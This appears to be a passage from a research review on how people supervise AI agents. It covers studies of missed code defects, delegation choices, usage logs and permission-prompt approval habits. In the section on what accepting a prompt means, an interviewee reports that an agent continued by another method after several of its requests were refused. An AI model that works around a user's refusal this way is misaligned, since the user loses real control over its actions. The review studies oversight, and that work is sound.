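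In this experiment, all three tasks with flawed plans were high-risk and all three with correct plans were low-risk. A difference between the two groups of tasks could therefore come from the risk or from whether the plan was correct, so we can't conclude that people check less when the stakes are high. People who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less.

### Errors that nobody points out

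In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed all the checks. Participants readily noticed the defects that made a check fail but often missed those that passed, and they were often highly confident when they missed one.

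Many of those who missed a silent defect had tried to check the work. Some ran generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some saw the evidence and misread it. For example, a program that mishandles leap years will still pass tests that use only ordinary dates. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between feeling vigilant, behaving vigilantly and running checks that can reveal the problem. They recorded where people looked, what they clicked and how their heart rate varied, but none of these signals alone shows that someone evaluated the code.

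This is a serious problem for anyone who measures oversight by review time or the number of files opened, and reviewers' confidence is no better a guide. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's actions with 12 people, who found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations. But when participants missed an error, they reported higher confidence that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. With so few people, both figures are very uncertain, but the second is consistent with the larger programming study. A clearer record of an agent's actions may reassure people about work they have not properly checked.

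### The Milan study

Chiatti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano studied whether people choose to check an AI's work. The 56 participants, most of them computer science students, each completed seven trials, for a total of 392. In each trial, they watched a video of someone doing everyday things and answered a question about the order of events, such as what the person did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Finally, they said whether they would reject the AI's help in summarising a similar video, use it but verify the output independently, or delegate the task fully.

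They chose to verify in 230 trials (59%), rejected the AI in 114 (29%) and delegated fully in 48 (12%).

Trust strongly predicted these choices. When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 62%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 31. Participants rated their trust immediately before choosing, so some may have made the two answers match.

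In this study, high trust did not usually lead to full delegation. Participants rated their trust at 3 or 4 in 217 trials. They chose to verify in 146 of these, rejected the AI in 26 and delegated fully in 45. Even at the maximum rating of 4, they wanted to verify more often (37 trials) than to delegate fully (27). They rarely delegated fully without high trust, doing so only three times with a rating of 2 or less.

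Participants also delegated more as the session went on. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by a factor of about 1.22 with each task, or about 3.3 from the first task to the seventh, but trust did not rise similarly. Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because participants may have been learning, getting used to the AI or getting tired. If it holds up, people may delegate more with experience even when they report no more trust, and repeated trust surveys would miss the change.

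The experiment also showed half of the participants an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video, alongside the AI's text answer. These participants were more willing to delegate, but their delegation did not clearly match their trust any better. This result is only suggestive because the groups were small and uneven, and the researchers filled them by quota instead of purely at random.

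The main limitation is that the choices were hypothetical. Participants who chose "use with verification" did not have to verify anything, and those who chose full delegation did not face the consequences of a bad summary. Verification sounds responsible and choosing it took no effort, so 59% is probably higher than the share who would have checked a real summary at the end of a working day.

Chiatti and colleagues propose recording "enacted delegation traces", which show what a person hands over, how she oversees it afterwards and whether she takes back control. Suppose a student asks the AI to work out the order of events in a recorded lesson. She checks one segment of the video, accepts part of the answer, then notices a mistake and finishes the work by hand. A trace would keep this sequence, most of which would be lost under a single label such as "delegated" or "verified". The researchers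 would also record the time pressure, how competent the AI seemed and what was at stake. They suggest varying these conditions in a new experiment in which students answer questions about recorded lessons and can give parts of the work to an AI. Students would earn points for correct answers and lose points for not providing supporting evidence.

Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built the system that would record the traces, so this proposal is untested. Scope and recovery look easier to record than oversight. A log can show that the student opened a video segment, but the programming study suggests that people can inspect an agent's work at length without learning whether it is correct. The traces would therefore be most informative for tasks with planted errors, where the researchers would know what a useful check had to find.

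### How far the results carry over

Most of these participants were students or people paid to take part in online studies. The Milan participants were also young, technically trained and familiar with AI. The 12% rate of full delegation therefore isn't a reliable estimate for the general public. Differences between conditions, such as the gap between visible and silent defects, are more likely to hold for other groups, although experienced programmers or careful bookkeepers may well catch more defects.

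The stakes were also small. In the study by He and colleagues, participants handled a simulated $12,000 credit card debt but earned an extra £0.05 for a correct result. Someone paying her own debt would probably read the plan more carefully. But people who know that researchers are watching may check more than usual, especially if they are wearing eye trackers. These effects work in opposite directions and nobody knows which is larger, so we can't correct for them by simply adjusting the results up or down.

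The frequency of errors may matter even more. Half of He and colleagues' plans were flawed, and a participant who notices one mistake has reason to look for others. Good agents make mistakes less often, and people can stop checking after a run of successes. In interviews before Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." An experiment with one error in 200 tasks would be closer to ordinary use, but it would need many more tasks to observe the same number of missed errors.

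The success rates in He and colleagues' study are also out of date, because they come from GPT-3.5. The finding that people trusted flawed plans that were orderly and plausible may last longer, because better models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Despite these problems, experiments provide two things that surveys and ordinary usage records usually lack. The first is a known right answer. If a company's records show that an employee approved 500 payments without changing any, she may have checked them all and found no mistakes, or checked none. If researchers know that ten of the payments were wrong, they can tell that she missed all ten.

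These experiments also provide evidence about causes. In ordinary use, people who often intervene may have harder tasks or worse agents, so their results may be poor even if intervening helps. He and colleagues decided which participants could intervene, so it is reasonable to credit that ability with the rise in correct trips to Japan from 6% to 23%.

A firm could run a controlled experiment during its approvers' usual work. It could add invoices with known errors to the batches that an agent submits for approval, randomly vary how much detail the approvers see, and block the false payments before any money leaves. The approvers would have their usual incentives, and the test errors could be as rare as real ones. Staff would have to know that such tests happen, which might make them more careful, but they would not know which invoices were tests.

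## Usage logs: how often, how much and how long

Companies that run AI agents log how people use them outside experiments, often over months and with real money and files. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, but most published analyses come from the companies that sell the agents.

The most detailed analysis is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which tracks the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, up to June 2026. It covers people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own workers. All six researchers work for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

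### From messages to percentages

A provider can analyse its logs without staff reading anyone's messages. It chooses which accounts to include, usually draws a random sample, and has an AI model label each message by topic or task. Researchers then work with totals for groups of users.

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied the use of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. They sampled 100,000 agent users and classified all their requests to the agent between July and October 2025. The model that assigned the labels received a rewritten description of what the user wanted, with context such as the website, instead of the original wording. It returned labels such as "travel", "lodging" and "book lodging".

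Small groups need extra privacy protection because an unusual job title can identify its holder. Johnston and colleagues printed a job title only if it occurred in at least two outside organisations or within OpenAI. Rules like this can also hide rare uses that matter a lot. If a provider published figures only for groups of at least 100 users, 40 people whose agents pay wages would be counted only in a broader group such as "finance".

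Excluding accounts or activity can also hide serious use. Yang and colleagues left out business customers, people who had opted out of data retention for training, and all activity in private browsing mode. People with confidential tasks to delegate are probably more common among those excluded. *How are AI agents used?* adds that usage studies mostly cover American platforms, so there is little evidence on Chinese ones.

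Usage logs can also be mislabelled. Yang and colleagues compared their labels with a reference set of 1,000 requests and found 89% agreement on topics and 81% on specific tasks. That is good enough to compare large categories, but for rare actions, as in surveys, even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count. The model labelled about 0.1% of requests as booking lodging. If it wrongly gave that label to one in 2,000 of the other requests, about half of the requests labelled as bookings would be mistakes.

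A provider also has to decide what counts as using an agent, and the product's name is a poor guide. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns called an external tool, but so did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, which Johnston and colleagues treat as the conversational product. If people sent ChatGPT more than about 2.8 messages for each one they sent Codex, ChatGPT had more tool-calling turns than Codex. Many of ChatGPT's calls may only have been web searches. Yang and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program.

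### Accounts, active users and people who stay

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, can browse the web, send emails and book travel. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026). The headline of that article, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, has "used" instead of "set up", but CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports the figure as accounts. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people used Muse, because someone can open an account and never ask the agent to do anything.

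Counts of active users are smaller, and they depend on what "active" means. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The stricter count can miss people who rely on Muse, because the agent also acts proactively and suggests ideas, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The other million could include people whose agent was carrying out an earlier instruction, such as rebooking a flight while they slept, as well as people who only glanced at a suggestion.

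Zuckerberg also said that a quarter of the people who had set up Muse, or about 2.5 million, used it daily. That suggests Muse quickly became a habit for many people. The figure does not measure retention, which is the share of people who start in a given week and still use the product some weeks later. A large number of new users can make retention look higher than it is.

Suppose a million people open an account each week for six weeks, and 60% of each week's group use the agent in their first week, 20% in their second, and 10% in each week after that. In the sixth week, 1.2 million of the 6 million account holders use it, or 20%. If nobody else signs up, only 600,000 use it two weeks later. None of these reports on Muse gives a retention rate, and six weeks after launch there had been little time to measure one.

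Comparisons between early and late users have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues found that people in the first group to get access to Comet, on 9 July, made on average nine times as many agent requests as people who got access on 2 October. They take this as a sign that early adopters drive use. But the data ended on 22 October, so the first group had about five times as long to make requests. If everyone had started as soon as they could, the first group would have made less than twice as many requests per day as the later group.

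Among the Muse figures, those on purchases come closest to measuring consequential actions. Osmonbekov reports that shopping was the most common use, that the average purchase was over $200, and that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. Sizov (2026), reporting the same statement in the Ukrainian article *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, links the $200 average to "more than a quarter" of engaged users. This could mean that more than a quarter of them bought something, or that more than a quarter of the buyers spent that much on average.

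Even on the simpler reading, an average doesn't show how many purchases people made. Nine purchases of $50 and one of $1,600 average $205. People may also have approved every order, so the figure is consistent with the surveys in which only 7% to 11% would let an agent buy without asking. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete, which gives it a reason to emphasise spending. To show reliance, Meta would need to publish how many people completed a purchase in a month, how many bought again the next month, and how many orders they cancelled or returned.

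### Share of output

A count of users doesn't show how much each person uses a product, so Johnston and colleagues also count output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of individual users' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. Among organisational users, 17.3% had used Codex, which produced 63.3% of their tokens.

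These figures imply that the average individual Codex user generated roughly 20 or more times as many tokens in Codex as the average individual ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. Among organisational users, the ratio was about eight to ten. In both groups, a minority used Codex very heavily.

The same imbalance explains a puzzling pair of numbers about engineers in outside organisations. Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. To get the lower figure, Johnston and colleagues calculated each engineer's Codex share and averaged the results, so everyone counted equally. To get the higher one, they added up everyone's tokens before dividing, so heavy users counted for more. An invented group of 100 engineers comes close to both:

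| Engineers | ChatGPT tokens each | Codex tokens each | Codex share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 1 million | 2 million | 67% |
| 10 | 1 million | 70 million | 99% |

Averaging by person gives

(65 × 0% + 25 × 67% + 10 × 99%) ÷ 100 ≈ 27%,

while pooling the tokens gives

(25 × 2 + 10 × 70) ÷ (100 × 1 + 25 × 2 + 10 × 70) = 750 ÷ 850 ≈ 88%.

Most of the engineers in this example never use Codex, and nobody has a share near 27%. If the ten heaviest users left, the pooled share would fall to 36%. A headline saying "engineers do 88% of their AI work with agents" would describe only a few people. The gap was proportionally larger for legal staff, at 1.9% by person and 17.6% pooled.

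Tokens are also a poor measure of how much depends on the work. An agent can produce thousands of them while renaming a variable throughout a program, but someone may make a medical decision based on a 200-word answer. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly token output of the median OpenAI employee in a legal role rose 13-fold, but the amount of legal work they did is unlikely to have grown that much. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth in tokens partly to the move from chatbots to agents, which generate more text for each request.

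### The size of a task

The time a task would take a person is a better sign of what people are willing to hand over. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one request that would take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

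These estimates came from a language model, gpt-5-mini. For each conversation, it estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI, excluding waiting time and the agent's own running time. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, so the estimates leave out organisational accounts.

To check the method, the researchers had the model estimate times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers, so the model can roughly distinguish hard problems from easy ones. This doesn't show that it can correctly judge which tasks reach the eight-hour threshold. If it doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but four-hour tasks would count as eight-hour ones.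 Codeforces problems are also self-contained puzzles for contests that last a few hours, unlike a day's work on an unfamiliar program.

Part of the rise could have come from people sending more requests, since each one is another chance to send a big one. If users are alike and send k times as many requests of the same kinds, the share who send at least one large request changes from p to

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

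With k = 2.8, the one-hour share would rise from 35.4% to about 70%, which matches the observed rise. But the eight-hour share would rise only from 2.1% to about 6%, far below the observed 25.6%. More frequent use alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change, and individual users probably did start asking for bigger tasks.

This measures how ambitious people's requests are. The model estimated the size of each request, so an agent that failed at an eight-hour task counts as much as one that succeeded. A larger request also doesn't necessarily have higher stakes. Building a video game for fun could take a person 40 hours, while wiring a deposit for a house takes five minutes.

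### Running time, parallel agents and saved instructions

Johnston and colleagues also measured how long agents ran. They added up the running time of each person's turns, excluding gaps of more than 30 minutes, when the agent was usually paused or waiting for the user. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily figure was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running nonstop. Outside OpenAI, the median user ran Codex only occasionally.

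Long running times show that people leave agents to work without giving new instructions, although they may still be watching. Running time also depends on the technology, since a slower model takes longer to do the same task and an agent that keeps retrying a failed step can run for hours without achieving anything.

Running several agents at once is somewhat stronger evidence that people have changed how they work, because nobody can closely follow five agents simultaneously. The researchers counted agents as running at once when turns in separate conversations overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and took each user's peak for the week. Among OpenAI workers, 28.6% had at least five running at some point. Those agents could have been doing different jobs, or attempting the same job so that the person could pick the best result.

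People can also save instructions for an agent to reuse, which Codex calls "skills". A team might write one that explains how to prepare its monthly sales report. The share of weekly Codex users who used any skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. But this includes people who used only the skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, which take no effort to set up. Skills that users write themselves are better evidence of a routine, since few people would document a procedure they expected to use only once.

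| Measure | Individual | Organisational | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex, of active ChatGPT or Codex users | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Ran agents in parallel, of Codex users | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Used a skill, of Codex users | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Organisational users were at least 17 times as likely as individual users to have used Codex. Among those who had used it, the two groups were about equally likely to run agents in parallel and did not differ much in their use of skills. Adoption can therefore spread widely without the typical user making much more use of such features.

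OpenAI's workers are far ahead on every row, but they have no limits on use, know the models well, and took part in a company effort to adopt Codex that included training sessions. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from about 20% in early April to about 75% within a month. The company's encouragement may have contributed as much to that rapid rise as growing trust did.

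### Searches, purchases and job applications

Few people use Codex to shop, so Comet is a better source on consumer tasks. In Yang and colleagues' sample, shopping made up 10% of agent requests and travel 6.7%. Most of these requests were for information. The table shows how often each kind of request included a search and how often a purchase or booking, though a request could include both.

| Subject of the request | Search | Purchase or booking |
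|---|---|---|
| Goods | 72% | Under 5% |
| Services | 55% | 20% |
| Flights and transport | 93% | 9.5% |
| Lodging | 93% | 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% |

These purchases and bookings made up at most about 1.1% of all agent requests. The booking people requested most often was a restaurant table, which is usually easy to cancel. If people use Muse similarly, much of the "shopping" that Meta reports is browsing.

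Actions that don't involve spending money can also be consequential. A clumsy job application, for example, can harm the user more than a small purchase they regret. Completing job applications accounted for 2.3% of Comet requests and creating social media posts or messages for another 2.3%, so each was about twice as common as all the purchases and bookings combined. The labels describe what the user wanted the agent to do, so they don't show whether it submitted the application or whether the user read it first.

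The figures also depend on which sites and accounts agents can access. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* reports that a federal court blocked Comet's agents from password-protected Amazon accounts in March 2026. Amazon's site had accounted for 3.5% of agent requests in the earlier data. A later fall in purchases through Comet could therefore result from the court order rather than a change in trust.

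Yang and colleagues followed the same users over time and found that consecutive requests usually stayed within one topic. Travel requests were the least likely to be followed by another on the same topic, and travel made up a smaller share of all requests than of users' first requests. Perhaps people first try an agent for planning a holiday and later use it mostly for documents, though most people also plan trips less often than they edit documents.

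Comet's labels at least separate searching from buying. Codex's labels are less useful for judging stakes because one covers both drafting and sending messages, and another covers configuring software both on a programmer's own computer and on live systems that customers use. A provider could split these categories without collecting more data.

### Checking and using the work

Follow-up messages are among the few signs in a log that someone looked at the result. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two Perplexity products, an AI search engine and a more autonomous agent called Computer. It uses 10,000 pairs of sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one to each product. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search engine. In follow-up messages, people gave Computer fewer step-by-step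 instructions than they gave the search engine, and more often asked it to verify or extend what it had done.

This suggests that some checking continues when people delegate more. But asking an agent to verify its own work is weak oversight. The conversation also may not show checks that people do themselves, such as recalculating a column in the finished spreadsheet.

The study also reports that people showed dissatisfaction after 1.3% of requests to Computer and 2.9% of requests to the search engine, and describes the lower rate as better quality. PPC Land, a marketing news site, objects that the researchers inferred dissatisfaction from the user's next message, such as a correction or a repeated request. A user who accepts a polished but wrong report therefore counts as satisfied, and the experiments with silent defects suggest that users often do this. PPC Land also points out that three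 of the four researchers work for Perplexity and that the users were mostly enthusiasts and paying subscribers.

By the end of the three-month study, the total number of requests to Computer had reached 84 times the number in the first week. Because this is a running total, it would have reached about 13 times the first week's number even if weekly use had stayed level. Use still grew fast, with average weekly requests about six and a half times the first week's.

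Logs of requests also leave out what happens to the finished work. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* summarises the best evidence on this, a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autonomous coding agents raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of software releases by only 30%. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products, and some may have been waiting for a person to review it. Customers do not yet depend on unreleased code, though it may have taught developers a great deal about what the agent can do.

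## Approvals, interruptions and permission settings

Some agent products record both how much work people give the agent and how they control it while it works. Most published figures of this kind come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so they cover writing software rather than tasks such as paying bills or booking flights.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow web page. Before running a command on her computer, the agent shows a permission prompt, which she accepts or refuses. She can turn on auto-approval for one kind of command or for everything. She can interrupt the agent at any point, and it can stop to ask her a question, such as which of two designs she prefers. The product can log all of this, along with the length of each turn.

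Organisations can collect these records for their own staff. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code logs whether each permission request received an "accept" or a "reject", and whether that answer came from the settings, a script or a person. It also logs how long the agent waited for the answer. Anthropic keeps the same kind of record in Cowork, another of its agents.

The source of an answer matters because many accepted actions may involve no human decision. If a rule in the settings allows 900 commands and a person approves 97 of another 100, the log contains 997 acceptances, but a person made only 97 of them. Claude Code also writes a separate entry whenever a tool finishes running. That entry is always marked "accept", because a refused action never runs, so an analyst who counted these entries would find 100% approval however often people refused.

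### Claude Code users in the February 2026 study

Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

The longest turns also grew between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be due to a fast-growing number of new users and a return from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

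Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is the best evidence for this, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more.

Part of that rise could be mechanical, however. Someone who sees a prompt can object by refusing it, while someone on auto-approval has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise as people turned off prompts, even if they objected exactly as often as before. To see whether this could explain the whole rise, let *a* be the interruption rate with prompts and *b* the rate on auto-approval, and assume that neither changes with experience. If turns divide between the two modes as sessions do, then

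0.8a + 0.2b = 5%

0.6a + 0.4b = 9%,

which gives a = 1% and b = 21%. Such a large gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably do interrupt more within at least one of the modes. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would settle it.

### What interruptions are for

People often interrupt agents for reasons other than preventing harm. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

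In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they intervene when the agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent may therefore be a poor substitute for permission prompts, which can stop a dangerous command before it runs. Without a prompt, a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has time to interrupt it.

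*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent collection of logs, shows a somewhat different pattern. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who publish their coding agents' logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and this rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. These developers seem to have let agents write more of their code without interrupting more often, although new people were also joining the dataset.

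Interruptions were also a small part of how these users steered the agent. About 46% of their messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had stopped. A language model classified the messages, so the figure is approximate. Of the interrupted turns, 14.7% ended just after the agent had finished a plan, although finishing a plan accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. In those cases, users rejected the plan before the agent had changed any code.

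The two studies disagree about how often the agent asks questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted the agent. They may have counted only uses of the product's built-in question tool, while Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn ended. A question written in ordinary text at the end of a reply would then appear only in Anthropic's count. The number of questions also depends on the model as well as the user, since Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

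### Different people and harder tasks

Anthropic's comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published the results 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The figure of over 40% therefore describes very heavy users and may not apply to someone who opens the program twice a week.

The increase in auto-approval could arise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 complete 750 sessions but only 15 of the 80 do, auto-approvers will make up 10 of the 25 experienced users, or 40%.

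Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Among its employees, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More experience therefore doesn't always bring more intervention, though a rate per session isn't directly comparable with a rate per turn.

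When a study follows the same people over time, a change in who uses the agent can't explain its results. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to shared projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The rise was tied to reviewers' experience rather than the date, so better agents are unlikely to be the main explanation. The submissions had not become smaller either, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The study covers reviews of finished code, but researchers could use the same method for permission prompts.

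### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many prompts that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show whether people are approving by reflex. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the approval rates of a perfect reviewer and someone who approves everything without looking will differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

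Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. A lower rejection rate for commands is only weak evidence that they read those prompts carelessly, because people have many more reasons to dislike a plan than a command that lists the files in a folder.

In a more informative experiment from the same article, a research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

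Testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may well catch more dangerous commands. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing the prompts.

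Approval prompts can also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a prompt may show a short command that starts a script but not what the script will do, so even a careful reader could approve it without understanding the consequences.

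Permission rules make approval rates harder to compare. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 90 of them to run routine tests, and the user refuses three of the other ten. Her approval rate is 97%. If she adds a rule that always allows the tests, she sees only the other ten requests. She still refuses three, so her approval rate falls to 70%, although the agent does the same things as before.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, about 48% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. These users could still see prompts for other actions, so a count of sessions on full auto-approval may miss them.

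### What people mean when they accept

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners what they do when a permission prompt appears. They interviewed 18 people between June and August, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The true share of careful readers is probably lower than reported, as with other survey answers about checking.

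The interviews show why the same click can mean different things. One person worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another felt that reading prompts made the agent pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third said they had three hours to deliver some work, decided to read nothing, and tested the result before release.

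Others paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Approving the agent's requests without reading them may be reasonable there. In the survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. If a log records only the click, researchers can't tell these people from someone who approves the same command on a live system out of boredom.

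Someone may also read a prompt and misunderstand it. One interviewee approved an action expecting one result, and the agent did something else. The same interviewee once refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued using another method. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. A recorded refusal therefore shows that the agent did not get permission for one action, but the agent may still have reached the same result another way.

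Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines. Strict settings can also be misleading. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that standing rules people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action separately or leaving the review to a model. Most of those rules required the agent to ask first, but people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

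Developers who review code closely do not necessarily review approval prompts closely. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine prompts less closely, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. Still, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, which fits Anthropic's view that many people supervise without reading every prompt.

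### When the default changes

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Under that default, a session without prompts usually meant someone had chosen to remove them. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the prompts for individual actions. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for people who had set a different default. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans.

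Once a company removes prompts by default, their absence no longer shows what a user chose. For example, 30 of 100 users might have turned prompts off while the other 70 have never opened the settings. If the company then removes prompts by default and five of the 70 switch them back on, the share of users without prompts rises from 30% to 95%. Only those five users changed their behaviour, and 65 of the 95 without prompts never made a choice.

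The old default distorted the figures in the opposite direction. Some new users in the February study probably approved each action manually only because they had not found the auto-approval setting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

A new default can also change the other measures. People can no longer refuse at a prompt, so they may interrupt more. Turns may look longer because fewer prompts break up the work, or shorter if the earlier figures included time spent waiting for an answer. Anyone comparing figures from before and after August has to separate these effects from changes in trust.

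People who signed up just before the 14 August switch should be similar to those who signed up just after it, so comparing their first few sessions could show how far the default determines whether people see prompts. If almost everyone keeps whichever default they get, settings are poor evidence of reliance.

### Telling the explanations apart

Some of the missing information is easy to collect. For example, a screening questionnaire in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) includes a question about how often people choose "Always Allow" "simply to get the prompt to stop appearing". Other information requires following the same people over time or testing them with requests they should refuse.

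| Signal | Possible explanations | Information that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly every prompt | The requests are harmless; the user does not read them; a sandbox limits the damage | How many planted bad requests the user refuses, and where the agent is running |
| Refuses a prompt | The action is dangerous; the user wants a different approach | The user's reason, and what the agent does next |
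| Uses auto-approval | Trust; fatigue; the default setting | Who changed the setting, when and why |
| Interrupts more often | Closer watching; harder tasks; no prompts to refuse; impatience | The same person's rate on similar tasks, with and without prompts, and the reason for each interruption |
| Agent asks more questions | Vaguer or harder tasks; a model trained to ask more | Question rates for the same tasks on different model versions |
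| Longer turns | More work left to the agent; a slower model; time spent waiting for approval | Waiting time, task size, and whether the user was watching |

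## Rating how much is at stake in each action

An approval log records the same click on "accept" whether the agent is about to list the files in a folder or wire the deposit for a house. To find the consequential actions, researchers have to rate how much is at stake in each one. They can use fixed rules that rate a tool by whether people can undo its effects, how much money it moves, which people it affects, or which industry or occupation it serves. They can also have a language model judge each action in context. Fixed rules are easy to apply and easier to check than a model's judgement, but they miss much of the context.

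### Whether anyone can undo it

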